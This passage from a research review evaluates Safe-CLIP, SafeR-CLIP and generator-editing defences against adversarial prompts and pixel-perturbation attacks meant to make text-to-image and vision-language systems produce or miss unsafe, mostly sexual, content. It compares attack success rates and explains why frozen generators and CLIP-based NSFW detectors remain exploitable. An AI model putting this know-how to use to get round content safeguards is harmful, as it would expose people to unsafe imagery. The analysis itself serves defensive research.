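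They then generated a picture for each unsafe caption, which gave about 4,500 pairs. After discarding pictures that the detectors classified as safe, they kept the 1,000 examples whose safe and unsafe captions were most similar, choosing from every category. The average similarity between the two captions is 0.81, compared with 0.62 in ViSU, as measured by a separate encoder.

In this test, as on ViSU, each encoder searches among safe and unsafe pictures and is scored by recall at 1. The table also gives each encoder's score when it uses a safe caption to search only safe pictures.

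| Encoder | ViSU, unsafe captions | ViSU, safe captions | NSFWCaps, unsafe captions | NSFWCaps, safe captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.8% | 36.8% | 3.8% | 69.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 14.5% | 49.1% | 35.4% | 76.6% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 27.9% | 52.0% | 79.5% | 81.8% |

Both fine-tuned encoders score more than twice as high on NSFWCaps as on ViSU, even though they were trained on ViSU. The search is easier on NSFWCaps for every encoder because it has 1,000 examples and ViSU's test set has 5,000, which leaves far fewer wrong pictures to choose from. CLIP's score with safe captions, for example, nearly doubles. The higher scores therefore don't show that the fine-tuned encoders handle unfamiliar captions better than familiar ones.

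The closer pairing also helps. If an encoder ignores the handgun and keeps everything else, the caption's embedding is close to that of the original caption about the vase, and the right photograph should rank first. With ViSU's mismatched pairs, such as the gun and the bundt cake, an encoder could ignore the unsafe detail completely and still miss the designated photograph. This may explain many of the misses on ViSU.

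Close pairing alone isn't enough, though. CLIP finds the safe picture only 3.8% of the time, because the unsafe picture next to it matches the caption better. The last two columns show that adding an unsafe detail barely affects SafeR-CLIP (79.5% against 81.8%) but cuts Safe-CLIP's score by more than half. This is good evidence that SafeR-CLIP has learned to ignore explicit unsafe details in scenes it didn't train on.

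There are two reasons for caution. The unsafe pictures in NSFWCaps came from the same image generator as those in ViSU, so the pictures are less unfamiliar than the captions. SafeR-CLIP's loss also trains the model directly for this test, by pushing each unsafe caption away from its own unsafe picture.

SafeR-CLIP's advantage over Safe-CLIP doesn't carry over to users' prompts. In Yousaf and colleagues' own tests on I2P, 16.0% of images were unsafe with SafeR-CLIP and 16.1% with Safe-CLIP. An encoder can get much better at ignoring a handgun that the caption mentions without improving on prompts that only hint at violence.

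### Misspellings, paraphrases and translations

Small spelling changes can move a CLIP embedding a long way, because the encoder splits words into fragments and a wrong letter can produce different ones. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) address this with LEAF, a method that trains the text encoder to give a misspelled caption the embedding that the original CLIP gave the correct one. LEAF does not target unsafe content, but some of their comparisons include a model labelled "SafeCLIP". Their list of sources identifies it as the ViT-L/14 model that Poppi and colleagues released, so those results apply to the original Safe-CLIP.

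For each caption, a search looked for the character changes that moved the embedding furthest. It could not create new English words, such as by changing "bear" to "beer". The resulting misspellings are therefore close to worst-case and much more disruptive than ordinary typing errors. After one change to a COCO caption, the average similarity to the original embedding was 0.56 for CLIP, 0.72 for Safe-CLIP and 0.87 for LEAF.

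Abad Rocamora and colleagues then generated images with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and recorded how often its built-in filter flagged one as NSFW:

| Characters changed in COCO captions | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64% | 0.44% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 0.96% | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 2.16% | 1.08% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 2.52% | 1.10% | 1.26% |
| 4 | 2.70% | 1.56% | 1.44% |

Safe-CLIP roughly halves the rate once the captions contain errors, but its rate still more than triples between zero and four changes. LEAF does about as well without safety training. This is probably because a badly misspelled caption can land almost anywhere in the embedding space, occasionally near something unsafe, and keeping the embedding in place prevents that.

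The numbers are too small for the details to mean much. On Flickr30k, another caption collection, the filter flagged 0.92% of images with Safe-CLIP and 0.84% with CLIP after one change, a difference of about four images in 5,000.

These captions were all harmless, so the experiment measures how often spelling errors produce an unsafe image by accident. It gives little evidence about deliberately misspelling an unsafe word to get it past the encoder. The misspelling might keep Safe-CLIP from recognizing and redirecting the word, or it might obscure the meaning so much that the generator draws something else. Neither Poppi and colleagues nor Yousaf and colleagues tested this.

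Evidence on paraphrase is just as limited. *TEA* (2026), which proposes another way to fine-tune the text encoder, lists indirect and paraphrased prompts among the known ways around generators' safety mechanisms. I2P contains many indirect prompts but doesn't pair them with explicit versions of the same request, so results on it can't isolate the effect of the rewording.

Some newer training sets have a similar gap. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), a method for erasing concepts from image generators, trains on short prompts in which the unwanted concept is always the grammatical subject. This is intended to avoid ambiguity, but it leaves out prompts where the concept is a passing detail or goes unnamed. The method trains only on English and reserves Chinese prompts for testing, a sensible way to check whether erasure depends on the language.

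A low unsafe-content score on translated prompts, however, can simply mean that the model didn't understand them. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) translated a set of unsafe prompts into Chinese and generated ten images per prompt with each of seven image generators. Two were diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, and both scored zero for unsafe content on every prompt. But their images were damaged or unrelated to the request, because the models couldn't interpret Chinese. The other five were built on multimodal language models, which can interpret Chinese, and the paper concluded that this understanding exposes them to greater risk.

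The same problem would affect a translation test of Safe-CLIP, since CLIP learned mostly from English text. A low score on Chinese prompts would be informative only if the encoder also handled harmless Chinese prompts correctly.

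## Adversarial prompts against the fine-tuned text encoder

An attacker can try thousands of prompts and keep the few that work, so an encoder that handles most prompts well may still be easy to defeat. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that most safety methods of the time dealt with plainly malicious prompts and neglected adversarial ones. Poppi and colleagues likewise tested Safe-CLIP's effect on image generation with ViSU and I2P, neither of which contains adversarial prompts. The attack results below come from later papers that used Safe-CLIP as a baseline for their own defences.

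### Why a frozen generator leaves a way in

Safe-CLIP's training never touches the image generator. *TEA* sets out formally what follows from this. A text encoder τ turns a prompt p into vectors z, and a generator G turns z into an image. Let h(z) be the probability that G draws something unsafe when it receives z. Then

probability of an unsafe image from p = h(τ(p))

Fine-tuning changes the text encoder τ but not the generator G. Since h depends only on G, it stays the same. The vectors with a high h form the unsafe region. Before fine-tuning, plain requests for unsafe images mapped to this region. Most of them now map elsewhere, but G still produces unsafe images from vectors in the region. Removal in the strong sense, where no wording can produce an unsafe image, therefore fails if even one text maps there.

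Fine-tuning covered only the roughly 165,000 unsafe captions in ViSU, whereas CLIP's text encoder accepts more than 10^350 different prompts (up to 75 tokens each, from a vocabulary of about 49,000).

*TEA* also derives a bound on how often an encoder fails:

R(unsafe prompts) ≤ R(safe prompts) + ½ d

R is the average of h over a set of prompts, and d measures how easily a classifier can use the prompts' vectors to distinguish the unsafe set from the safe one. Half of d is the largest gap any classifier in a given family can achieve between the shares of unsafe and safe prompts it flags. If safe prompts give unsafe images 1% of the time and the largest gap is 10 percentage points, unsafe prompts can give unsafe images at most 11% of the time. If the two sets are indistinguishable, unsafe prompts therefore give unsafe images no more often, on average, than safe prompts do.

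A low bound on the average chance of producing an unsafe image doesn't rule out individual prompts that usually succeed. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 unsafe prompts have a 1% chance of producing an unsafe image and the other ten have a 90% chance. The average is only about 1.9%, but an attacker who finds one of the ten will usually succeed. The bound also covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution as the unsafe set, and an attacker can use prompts from outside that distribution.

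This shows only that successful prompts could exist. An encoder that mapped every text to the same harmless point would be immune to them, but useless. Safe-CLIP has to keep the embeddings of harmless captions roughly where they were, including captions about beaches, swimwear and classical paintings, so it can't move every caption out of the area around the unsafe region.

Another weakness of Safe-CLIP is that its losses compare one summary vector per caption, while Stable Diffusion reads a vector for every word fragment. An experiment in *TEA*, which normally trains the vectors at every word of a prompt, suggests why this matters. Training only the vectors at the words that named the unwanted concept raised the success rate of one attack (MMA) from 1.2% to 28.3% and that of another (P4D) from 2.2% to 7.0%. A third attack, Ring-A-Bell, failed completely in both cases. *TEA*'s explanation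 for the increases is that each word's vector in CLIP also draws on the words before it, so an unsafe word leaves traces that the generator can read in the vectors of the harmless words after it. The experiment didn't involve Safe-CLIP, but it shows that an attack can exploit vectors that training left alone.

Redirection might still help somewhat against adversarial prompts, because they seem to share enough of the embedding space with readable unsafe prompts that moving one kind partly moves the other. When Ahn and Jung trained their own defence, DES, on readable unsafe prompts, the embeddings of adversarial prompts moved as well. They also found that adversarial prompts' embeddings in the original CLIP had a positive cosine similarity with the embedding of the word "nudity". This is weak evidence on its own, because even the safe prompts they selected for being least like the unsafe ones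 had positive similarities.

### What the named attacks test

Six attacks recur in this literature, and they make different demands on a defence:

- **SneakyPrompt** uses reinforcement learning to find wordings that get past safety filters but still produce images like those from a forbidden request.
- **MMA** (MMA-Diffusion) looks for a text whose embedding closely matches that of a chosen explicit prompt; it also has a version that alters an input image.
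- **Ring-A-Bell** looks for texts whose embeddings combine an ordinary prompt with a general representation of the concept.
- **P4D** (Prompting4Debugging) looks for prompts that make a protected generator draw what an unprotected one would.
- **UDA** (UnlearnDiffAtk) optimises prompts directly against a model from which developers have tried to remove a concept.
- **CCE** (Circumventing Concept Erasure) learns a new vector that brings the concept back, so its result isn't something a user could type.

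Kim and Qi sort attacks by whether they need access to the generator's internals. P4D, UDA and CCE need this access, while MMA and Ring-A-Bell need only a text encoder. MMA and Ring-A-Bell therefore take less compute to run, but they never check the images the generator produces.

Whether a test is black-box or white-box depends on both the attack's design and how researchers use it. According to *ForceForget* (2026), another defence paper, P4D needs white-box access to its target. But Ahn and Jung used it as a black-box test by running existing P4D prompts on models the prompts had not been optimised for.

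### Reusing existing attack prompts

Ahn and Jung put Safe-CLIP's text encoder into Stable Diffusion v1.5 and tested it on four published sets of adversarial prompts. They used NudeNet to classify the images, so the test covers nudity but none of Safe-CLIP's other categories, such as violence or drug use.

| Black-box attack | No defence | Safe-CLIP | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 45.16% | 12.10% | 73% |
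| MMA | 73.93% | 21.21% | 71% |
| P4D | 94.93% | 50.37% | 47% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13% | 65.42% | 33% |
| Average | 78.04% | 37.28% | 52% |

Safe-CLIP roughly halves the average attack success rate, even though it was not trained on any adversarial prompts. But about two thirds of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and half of the P4D prompts still produce nudity. None of these prompts required access to Safe-CLIP.

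Even at the lowest attack success rate, 12.10%, Safe-CLIP offers little protection against a persistent attacker. At that rate, 15 of the 124 prompts in the SneakyPrompt set worked, so ten prompts picked at random would have about a 74% chance of including at least one that works. Since Safe-CLIP's weights are public, an attacker could also test all 124 prompts in private and keep the successful ones.

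A second test gave very similar results. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and included SafeR-CLIP, from the same research group. They also ran I2P's sexual prompts for comparison.

| Prompts | No defence | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 42.7% | 17.7% | 16.1% |
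| MMA | 80.4% | 25.2% | 24.6% |
| P4D | 82.4% | 57.7% | 43.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.1% | 65.4% | 73.8% |
| I2P, sexual | 34.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |

The four attacks come in the same order of success against Safe-CLIP as in Ahn and Jung's test, and the rates differ by at most about 7 points. The agreement is partly built in, because the two groups drew on the same published prompts. (*TEA* has a much higher MMA figure for Safe-CLIP, 52.1%, obtained with a lower detection threshold than it uses for other attacks.)

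SafeR-CLIP is not a clear improvement over Safe-CLIP. It does better on P4D but worse on Ring-A-Bell, and its average over the four attacks is 39.4%, compared with 41.5% for Safe-CLIP. The Ring-A-Bell set has only 107 prompts, so each model's score on it has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the difference could be chance. SafeR-CLIP is much better at ignoring an explicit detail in a caption, but this advantage has not extended to adversarial prompts.

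Attacks might also fail because the encoder garbles prompts in general, including adversarial ones. Yousaf and colleagues used TIFA, a test in which a vision-language model answers questions about whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. Undefended Stable Diffusion scored 76.3 and Safe-CLIP 60.1, with especially large losses on food and activities. Some attacks on Safe-CLIP may therefore have failed because the generator no longer followed prompts well, rather than because the encoder detected unsafe content.

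### Attacking with the weights in hand

Ahn and Jung also ran four attacks in a white-box setting.

| White-box attack | No defence | Safe-CLIP | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 73.93% | 17.27% | 77% |
| CCE | 35.13% | 18.52% | 47% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13% | 51.58% | 47% |
| UDA | 95.78% | 77.46% | 19% |
| Average | 75.74% | 41.21% | 46% |

UDA has the highest success rate of any attack on Safe-CLIP in either test. It works more than three quarters of the time, and Safe-CLIP lowers its success rate by only about a fifth. CCE's success rate against Safe-CLIP is low partly because the attack succeeds only 35.13% of the time with no defence. Safe-CLIP cuts that rate by about half.

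Oddly, the other two attacks succeed less often with full access. MMA's success rate is 17.27% with full access and 21.21% without it, while Ring-A-Bell's is 51.58% with full access and 65.42% without it. An attacker who has the weights can still use the black-box prompts, so the white-box rate should be at least as high as the black-box rate on the same set of requests.

The discrepancy may arise because the two tests used different prompts, as the arithmetic suggests. Safe-CLIP's black-box figure for Ring-A-Bell is exactly 70 out of 107, but no whole number of successes out of 107 gives 51.58% (55 gives 51.40% and 56 gives 52.34%). The smallest set that fits is 95 prompts, with 49 successes. For MMA, the white-box figures of all three text-encoder defences in the test (Safe-CLIP, AdvUnlearn and DES) fit a set of 110 prompts, with 19, 3 and 2 successes. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) used 1,000 MMA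 prompts in its tests. This reasoning assumes one image per prompt, and Ahn and Jung don't discuss the discrepancy in their account of the results.

If the sets differ, the white-box and black-box figures for these two attacks aren't comparable, and if they are the same, the white-box figures understate the risk. In either case, the figures aren't evidence that Safe-CLIP resists an informed attacker better than an uninformed one. Replacing the two white-box figures with their higher black-box counterparts would raise the white-box average from 41% to about 46%, which would still be a rough minimum.

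A fresh search could plausibly do worse than old prompts if it aims at the wrong target. MMA and Ring-A-Bell both aim at a target in the embedding space. If that target comes from the defended encoder, fine-tuning has already moved it away from the unsafe region, so the search may reach its target without reaching that region. Ahn and Jung use a similar idea in DES, which neutralises the embedding of "nudity" so that an attacker who extracts it gets nothing useful. An attack that fails this way doesn't show whether one with a better target would work. UDA avoids this problem because it also uses the frozen generator, which still produces unsafe images from the same embeddings as before.

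### Why success varies so much

Safe-CLIP removes 73% of SneakyPrompt's successes but only 19% of UDA's. Some of this difference comes from the prompts. SneakyPrompt's prompts produce nudity less than half the time even on an undefended generator, so a small shift in the embedding may be enough to make them fail.

Bad grammar is probably not the main reason the remaining attacks succeed. Safe-CLIP was trained on tidy captions, and *ShieldCLIP* describes many Ring-A-Bell prompts as syntactically noisy and many MMA prompts as ungrammatical. If strange text were the main problem, both attacks should still work well against Safe-CLIP, but it cuts MMA's success by more than twice as much as Ring-A-Bell's.

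How precisely an attack must match its target probably matters more. An MMA prompt imitates the embedding of one explicit prompt in one encoder, so even a small shift in the vectors can make it fail. A Ring-A-Bell prompt targets the concept in general and may evoke it so strongly that its embedding stays in the unsafe region even after shifting somewhat.

The I2P results in the second test offer some support for this. Safe-CLIP cut MMA's success by 69%, from 80.4% to 25.2%, but cut the success of ordinary sexual prompts by only 30%, from 34.3% to 24.0%. This suggests that many MMA prompts failed because the encoder's vectors had shifted. If Safe-CLIP had only weakened the concept of nudity, one would expect the optimised prompts to hold up at least as well as the ordinary ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, since I2P prompts are often indirect and may escape redirection because of it. Measuring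 where each set of prompts lands in Safe-CLIP's embedding space, as Ahn and Jung did for DES, would be a more direct check.

The last factor is whether the search involves the generator. P4D and UDA both involve it, and both do well against Safe-CLIP. They can exploit anything in the word-by-word vectors that affects the generator, including features that barely affect the summary vector Safe-CLIP was trained on. Attacks that use only the text encoder can miss these features. UDA also optimises against the defended model itself, whereas the P4D test reused existing prompts, which may explain why UDA succeeds 77% of the time and P4D only 50%. CCE also uses the generator's internals, but it was weak against every model in the test, including the undefended one.

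These explanations are specific to Safe-CLIP, and the ranking of attacks can change with the defence. Against UCE, another defence, MMA does better than Ring-A-Bell (33.30% versus 21.50%), whereas it does worse against Safe-CLIP. A defence tested against only one attack may therefore look much stronger or weaker than it is. The attack's name doesn't fully identify a test either, since *FlowErase-RL* uses three separate Ring-A-Bell sets.

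### Editing the generator instead

If the frozen generator is the weak point, an obvious alternative is to change it. ESD and UCE both do this, and both leave CLIP's text encoder alone. Kim and Qi describe ESD as fine-tuning the generator so that, when it receives the vectors for an unwanted concept, it removes noise as it would for a harmless target. UCE reaches a similar goal without a training run. It edits the matrices through which the generator reads the text, choosing new weights W to minimise

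‖W · c_erase − W₀ · c_target‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix, c_erase is the embedding of the unwanted concept and c_target is the embedding of its replacement. Extra terms protect other concepts. After the edit, the generator reads the unwanted embedding much as it used to read the replacement. In terms of the earlier formula, Safe-CLIP changes τ and leaves h as it was, while ESD and UCE change h and leave τ as it was.

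Ahn and Jung tested all three on the same generator:

| Attack | Safe-CLIP | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 12.10% | 0.81% | 6.45% |
| MMA, black-box | 21.21% | 8.50% | 33.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell, black-box | 65.42% | 26.17% | 21.50% |
| P4D | 50.37% | 26.10% | 33.09% |
| Black-box average | 37.28% | 15.40% | 23.59% |
| UDA | 77.46% | 60.56% | 67.61% |
| CCE | 18.52% | 18.12% | 25.66% |

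In the black-box test, fewer than half as many attacks succeed against ESD as against Safe-CLIP, and about two thirds as many succeed against UCE. Neither method seems to make the images noticeably worse. On ordinary captions, ESD has an FID score of 17.75 and UCE 16.99, compared with 17.49 for Safe-CLIP and 16.57 for the undefended generator.

ESD and UCE suppress nudity better than Safe-CLIP even without adversarial prompts, which partly explains their lower attack rates. On I2P, NudeNet found 105 exposed body parts with ESD and 216 with UCE, compared with 404 for Safe-CLIP.

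The comparison also favours methods that target a single concept. Safe-CLIP was trained on twenty categories, but this test measured only nudity, the concept ESD was set up to remove. Safe-CLIP did better than ESD on I2P's full range of unsafe content. No comparable attack test covers the other categories, so it is unclear whether ESD would keep its lead if it had to remove all twenty.

The gap narrows when attackers have full access. UDA succeeds 60.56% of the time against ESD and 77.46% against Safe-CLIP, so ESD is more robust but still not safe. CCE does about equally well against both. ESD and UCE change how the generator treats the embeddings used in the edit and those near them, but other embeddings can still lead to unsafe images, much as other texts can with Safe-CLIP.

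The white-box results for MMA and Ring-A-Bell reveal little about ESD or UCE. ESD and UCE have exactly the same scores as in the black-box test, and so do the three other generator-editing methods that Ahn and Jung tried. This is probably because the attacks need only a text encoder, and all five methods still use CLIP's original one, so attacking their encoder is the same as attacking ordinary CLIP. The results don't show what an attacker could do by exploiting the edited generator, which UDA and CCE test.

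Changing the generator doesn't guarantee robustness either. SPM, which attaches a small adapter to the generator, let through 65.26% of the black-box attacks on average, far more than Safe-CLIP. SalUn, which retrains the generator's most influential weights, let through only 3.02%, but its FID was worse, at 21.14. Safe Latent Diffusion also shows that results on ordinary prompts can be a poor guide to robustness. At its strong setting, it beat Safe-CLIP on I2P in Poppi and colleagues' tests, but in Ahn and Jung's tests it let through 61.58% of the attacks, including 97.20% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

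A text-encoder defence can still work when the generator is frozen. DES leaves the generator unchanged, and attacks on it succeeded 0.52% of the time on average in the same black-box test. The generator could still turn unsafe embeddings into unsafe images, as it could with Safe-CLIP, but the published prompts almost never produced such embeddings.

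## Unsafe and adversarial images

The attacks described so far all went through the text encoder. Captioning models and searches that start from an image depend on the image encoder. Researchers have tested Safe-CLIP's image encoder much less, and mostly with unaltered images.

### Real photographs

Poppi and colleagues took 1,000 unsafe photographs from each of three sources. Two of the sources, NudeNet's training data and a list of web links, contain only nudity and pornography. The third, the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), has pictures of harm, inequality and discrimination.

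They used the photographs in two tests. In the first, LLaVA described each photograph, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description was NSFW. In the second, they used each photograph to search a mix of unsafe ViSU captions and 10,000 ordinary web captions, and measured how often an unsafe caption ranked first.

| Photographs | Unsafe LLaVA descriptions, CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Cut | Unsafe search results, CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Cut |
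|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's training data | 62.6% | 26.7% | 57% | 65.6% | 28.8% | 56% |
| Web links | 46.8% | 19.4% | 59% | 57.4% | 24.7% | 57% |
| SMID | 22.2% | 11.7% | 47% | 41.4% | 34.5% | 17% |

Safe-CLIP more than halves the unsafe results for nudity, but about a quarter of the photographs from NudeNet's data still lead to an unsafe description, even without an attack. For images, Safe-CLIP therefore only partly achieves even the weakest kind of removal, in which ordinary inputs stop producing unsafe outputs.

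Where redirection works, the new caption is often wrong. For one sexual photograph, the top search result became "Harley Davidson belt inspection". Such errors follow from the design and are acceptable in a search engine, but a moderator who relied on these captions to find unsafe pictures would miss those pictures.

Newer versions of LLaVA show larger improvements. With NudeNet's photographs, unsafe descriptions fell from 69.2% to 15.1% for the smaller LLaVA 1.5 and from 66.4% to 10.0% for LLaVA 1.6. Both use a higher-resolution version of CLIP's image encoder, which Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way. This encoder did slightly worse than the standard one in the search test (63.4% to 32.3%, a cut of 49%), so better redirection in the shared embedding space doesn't seem to explain the larger improvements. LLaVA uses a separate vector for each patch of the picture, whereas search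 uses one summary vector, so the two tests can give different results.

Part of the improvement may come from LLaVA recognizing less in images generally. Safe-CLIP lowered LLaVA 1.5's perception score on MME, a general test for chatbots that accept images, from 1513.4 to 1267.5. A chatbot that misses more objects will presumably also miss some nudity, but a general loss of 16% is far too small to explain a 78% cut in unsafe descriptions.

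### Why images improve less than text

Safe-CLIP does better in the reverse direction, text-to-image retrieval. With unsafe captions as queries and the same photographs in the pool, it cut unsafe top results by 85%, 82% and 65%.

On ViSU's own test pictures, the share of unsafe images that retrieved their designated safe caption rose from 4.5% to 19.1%, a larger gain than for unsafe captions, so the image encoder didn't simply learn less. Its weakness appears with real photographs, which are unfamiliar to it because the unsafe pictures in ViSU are all synthetic. The unsafe captions in the reverse search came from ViSU's test split and closely resemble the training captions, so the comparison is between familiar text and unfamiliar pictures.

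The image encoder may also have learned a shortcut from ViSU, whose safe images are all real photographs and whose unsafe images are generated. It could do well on both the redirection and preservation losses by moving the embeddings of images that look generated and leaving those of photographs alone, whatever they show. Safe-CLIP must have learned more than this, or it wouldn't have improved on real nude photographs. But if it relies on the shortcut even partly, it will treat some unsafe real photographs as safe.

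A simple test for the shortcut would be to give the model harmless generated pictures. If their embeddings moved about as far as those of unsafe generated pictures, the model would be using the shortcut. Poppi and colleagues don't report such a test. ShieldCLIP's training should discourage the shortcut, since it keeps the embeddings of harmless generated pictures in place.

The picture labels are also less accurate than the caption labels. Raters found that roughly a quarter of the pictures ViSU labels unsafe were harmless, so the image encoder trains on many mislabeled examples. SafeR-CLIP's better-matched targets don't fully fix this. Yousaf and colleagues choose each target by comparing captions, so a picture that doesn't match its own caption still gets a target chosen for the caption.

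The training pictures can't fully explain the small improvement on SMID in the search test. ViSU's pictures may cover discrimination and unfairness poorly because these are difficult to draw, but when Poppi and colleagues trained a larger encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, on the same data, its unsafe results on SMID fell from 50.7% to 24.7%.

### Editing a picture under attack

Ahn and Jung tested Safe-CLIP on image editing, where a user supplies a picture, marks a region and describes what should fill it. They used the version of Stable Diffusion made for this task and attacked it with MMA, through either the text alone or both the text and the picture. They checked the results with NudeNet.

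| | Text, black-box | Text and picture, black-box | Text, white-box | Text and picture, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input pictures, before editing | 18.03% | 13.11% | 18.03% | 13.11% |
| No defence | 55.74% | 60.66% | 55.74% | 60.66% |
| Safe-CLIP | 24.59% | 32.79% | 44.26% | 45.90% |

This does not test Safe-CLIP's image encoder, because Stable Diffusion's editing version uses CLIP only for the text. A separate network compresses the input picture for the generator. Installing Safe-CLIP therefore changes how the system encodes the prompt but not how it encodes the picture, so Safe-CLIP can counter any effect of an altered picture only indirectly, by supplying safer text vectors.

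The first row matters because NudeNet had already flagged some of the pictures before anyone edited them. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number out of 61, which suggests a test set of that size. On that reading, the text attack produced 34 flagged pictures without a defence, of which 11 may have been flagged from the start. That leaves 23 that the attack added. Safe-CLIP reduced these to 4 in the black-box test but only to 16 in the white-box test. For the combined attack, the number fell from 29 to 12 and from 29 to 20. (This assumes that the flagged inputs stayed flagged after editing.)

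Safe-CLIP blocks most of the old text prompts, but less than a third of the added successes when the attacker has the weights. Attackers are expected to do better with the weights, but in Ahn and Jung's image-generation tests, the MMA attack was slightly less successful with full access.

Attacking the picture as well has a less clear effect. In the white-box test it added one success, 28 instead of 27. In the black-box test it added five, but with 61 pictures, each percentage has a margin of error of around 12 points.

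### How small pixel changes work

An attacker can target an image encoder directly by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to move its embedding a long way. Researchers limit the change with a budget, usually written ε. A digital picture stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 means no value may change by more than 2.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, contains 150,528 values. Suppose that changing any one value by one step shifts the picture's similarity to some caption by only a millionth. Changing all of them by two steps, each in the helpful direction, would shift the similarity by about 0.30. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by less than 0.001. With the encoder's weights, an attacker can calculate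 which direction helps. (Real encoders aren't this linear, but the example shows why tiny changes add up.)

Ordinary CLIP has essentially no resistance to adversarial changes to images. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the ViT-L/14 version classified 76.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but 0.0% after white-box changes of at most two steps. Training only the text encoder to resist misspellings left accuracy on the altered pictures at 0.0%, so the text encoder's robustness did not carry over to the image encoder.

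The same weakness affects systems that use CLIP to detect unsafe pictures. LAION's NSFW detector is a small classifier that reads the embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14, the version that Safe-CLIP fine-tunes. LAION used it to filter 176 million images out of its largest collection. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that the detector recognised 99.6% of unaltered pornographic pictures. A white-box attack with ε = 8/255 reduced this to 0%.

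That attack required access to both the encoder and the classifier. An attacker who knew only the encoder, which is public, still reduced detection to 28.2%. Croce and colleagues call this a grey-box attack and consider it realistic, because many systems add a private component to a public encoder.

### Adversarially trained image encoders

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the encoder during training and teach it to withstand the attacks. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a version for CLIP called FARE. With V and V₀ again standing for the new and original image encoders, the loss for a picture x is

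max ‖V(z) − V₀(x)‖², over all pictures z within ε of x

Each step searches for the altered copy z whose embedding is furthest from the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered picture, then adjusts V to move z's embedding back toward it. The method needs no labels or captions. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, and they took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

FARE measures distance instead of cosine similarity because LLaVA uses the full vectors, including their length. A cosine loss doesn't depend on length, so training can change the length, and Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this can harm chatbots built on the encoder. They were criticising an earlier kind of adversarial training, but all of Safe-CLIP's losses use cosine similarity too. Changes in length could therefore explain some of the damage Safe-CLIP does to LLaVA, though Poppi and colleagues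 didn't measure this.

Keeping the distance small also protects the encoder's other uses. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that for any caption, the picture's cosine similarity can change by at most

2 × ‖V(x) − V₀(x)‖ / (the length of V(x) or V₀(x), whichever is greater)

If the longer vector has length 10 and the embedding has moved by 0.5, no similarity can have changed by more than 0.1.

FARE restores a good part of the performance lost to attacks. On ImageNet, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 47.6%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 76.4% to 74.7%. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.5 on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. Attacks that changed the images by two steps lowered its average score from 76.2 to 2.25. With an encoder trained against changes of up to four steps, the average was 65.0 without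 an attack and 36.2 with one.

Croce and colleagues used a FARE encoder to detect pornography. Their detector compares each picture with a small labelled collection and copies the label of the nearest match. The table gives results for the grey-box attack with ε = 8/255, twice the size of the changes used in training.

| Detector | Harmless pictures accepted, unaltered | Unsafe pictures caught, unaltered | Unsafe pictures caught, altered |
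|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
| Nearest match, ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 4.2% |
| Nearest match, FARE encoder | 92.2% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION's detector and FARE encoder together | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The FARE encoder makes a very large difference. Flagging a picture when either detector classifies it as unsafe catches even more, but also rejects about a tenth of harmless pictures. With a third category for suggestive but non-pornographic pictures, the FARE encoder's result under attack was 75.0%. These figures aren't comparable with the 0% for LAION's detector under a white-box attack, because that is a harder test.

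FARE does not remove unsafe concepts from the encoder, however. It trains the encoder to match the original CLIP embedding of each picture, so an unsafe photograph keeps its original embedding. This suits a detector, which must still recognise unsafe pictures, but LLaVA with a FARE encoder could describe a nude photograph much as it did with the original one.

One could combine the two aims by changing the target. For an unsafe picture v′ with a safe counterpart v, the loss would be the largest value of ‖V(z) − V₀(v)‖² over all z close to v′. This would train the encoder to move the embeddings of the unsafe picture and its slightly altered copies toward V₀(v). Neither Safe-CLIP nor SafeR-CLIP does this, because both train only on unaltered pictures.

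### The missing test of Safe-CLIP

A literature search found no test of small pixel changes on the image encoder of Safe-CLIP or SafeR-CLIP. Their resistance to such attacks is unknown, but there are good reasons to expect it to be very low.

The most relevant evidence comes from a different task, judging which of two images looks more like a third. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned several CLIP image encoders for this task on ordinary pictures, using low-rank adapters as Poppi and colleagues did for Safe-CLIP. The tuned encoders were right about 95% of the time on unaltered pictures, but at most 0.5% of the time after changes of up to four steps. Ordinary fine-tuning with adapters added almost no robustness on this task, and there is no reason in Safe-CLIP's losses to expect it to do better.

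An attacker could, for example, use such changes to alter an unsafe photograph so that Safe-CLIP no longer redirects it and LLaVA describes it as it would have with the original CLIP. Like the frozen generator, LLaVA's language model can still produce unsafe output if it receives the right vectors. Images may also be easier to manipulate than prompts, because an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts but has to change a prompt by whole characters or word fragments.

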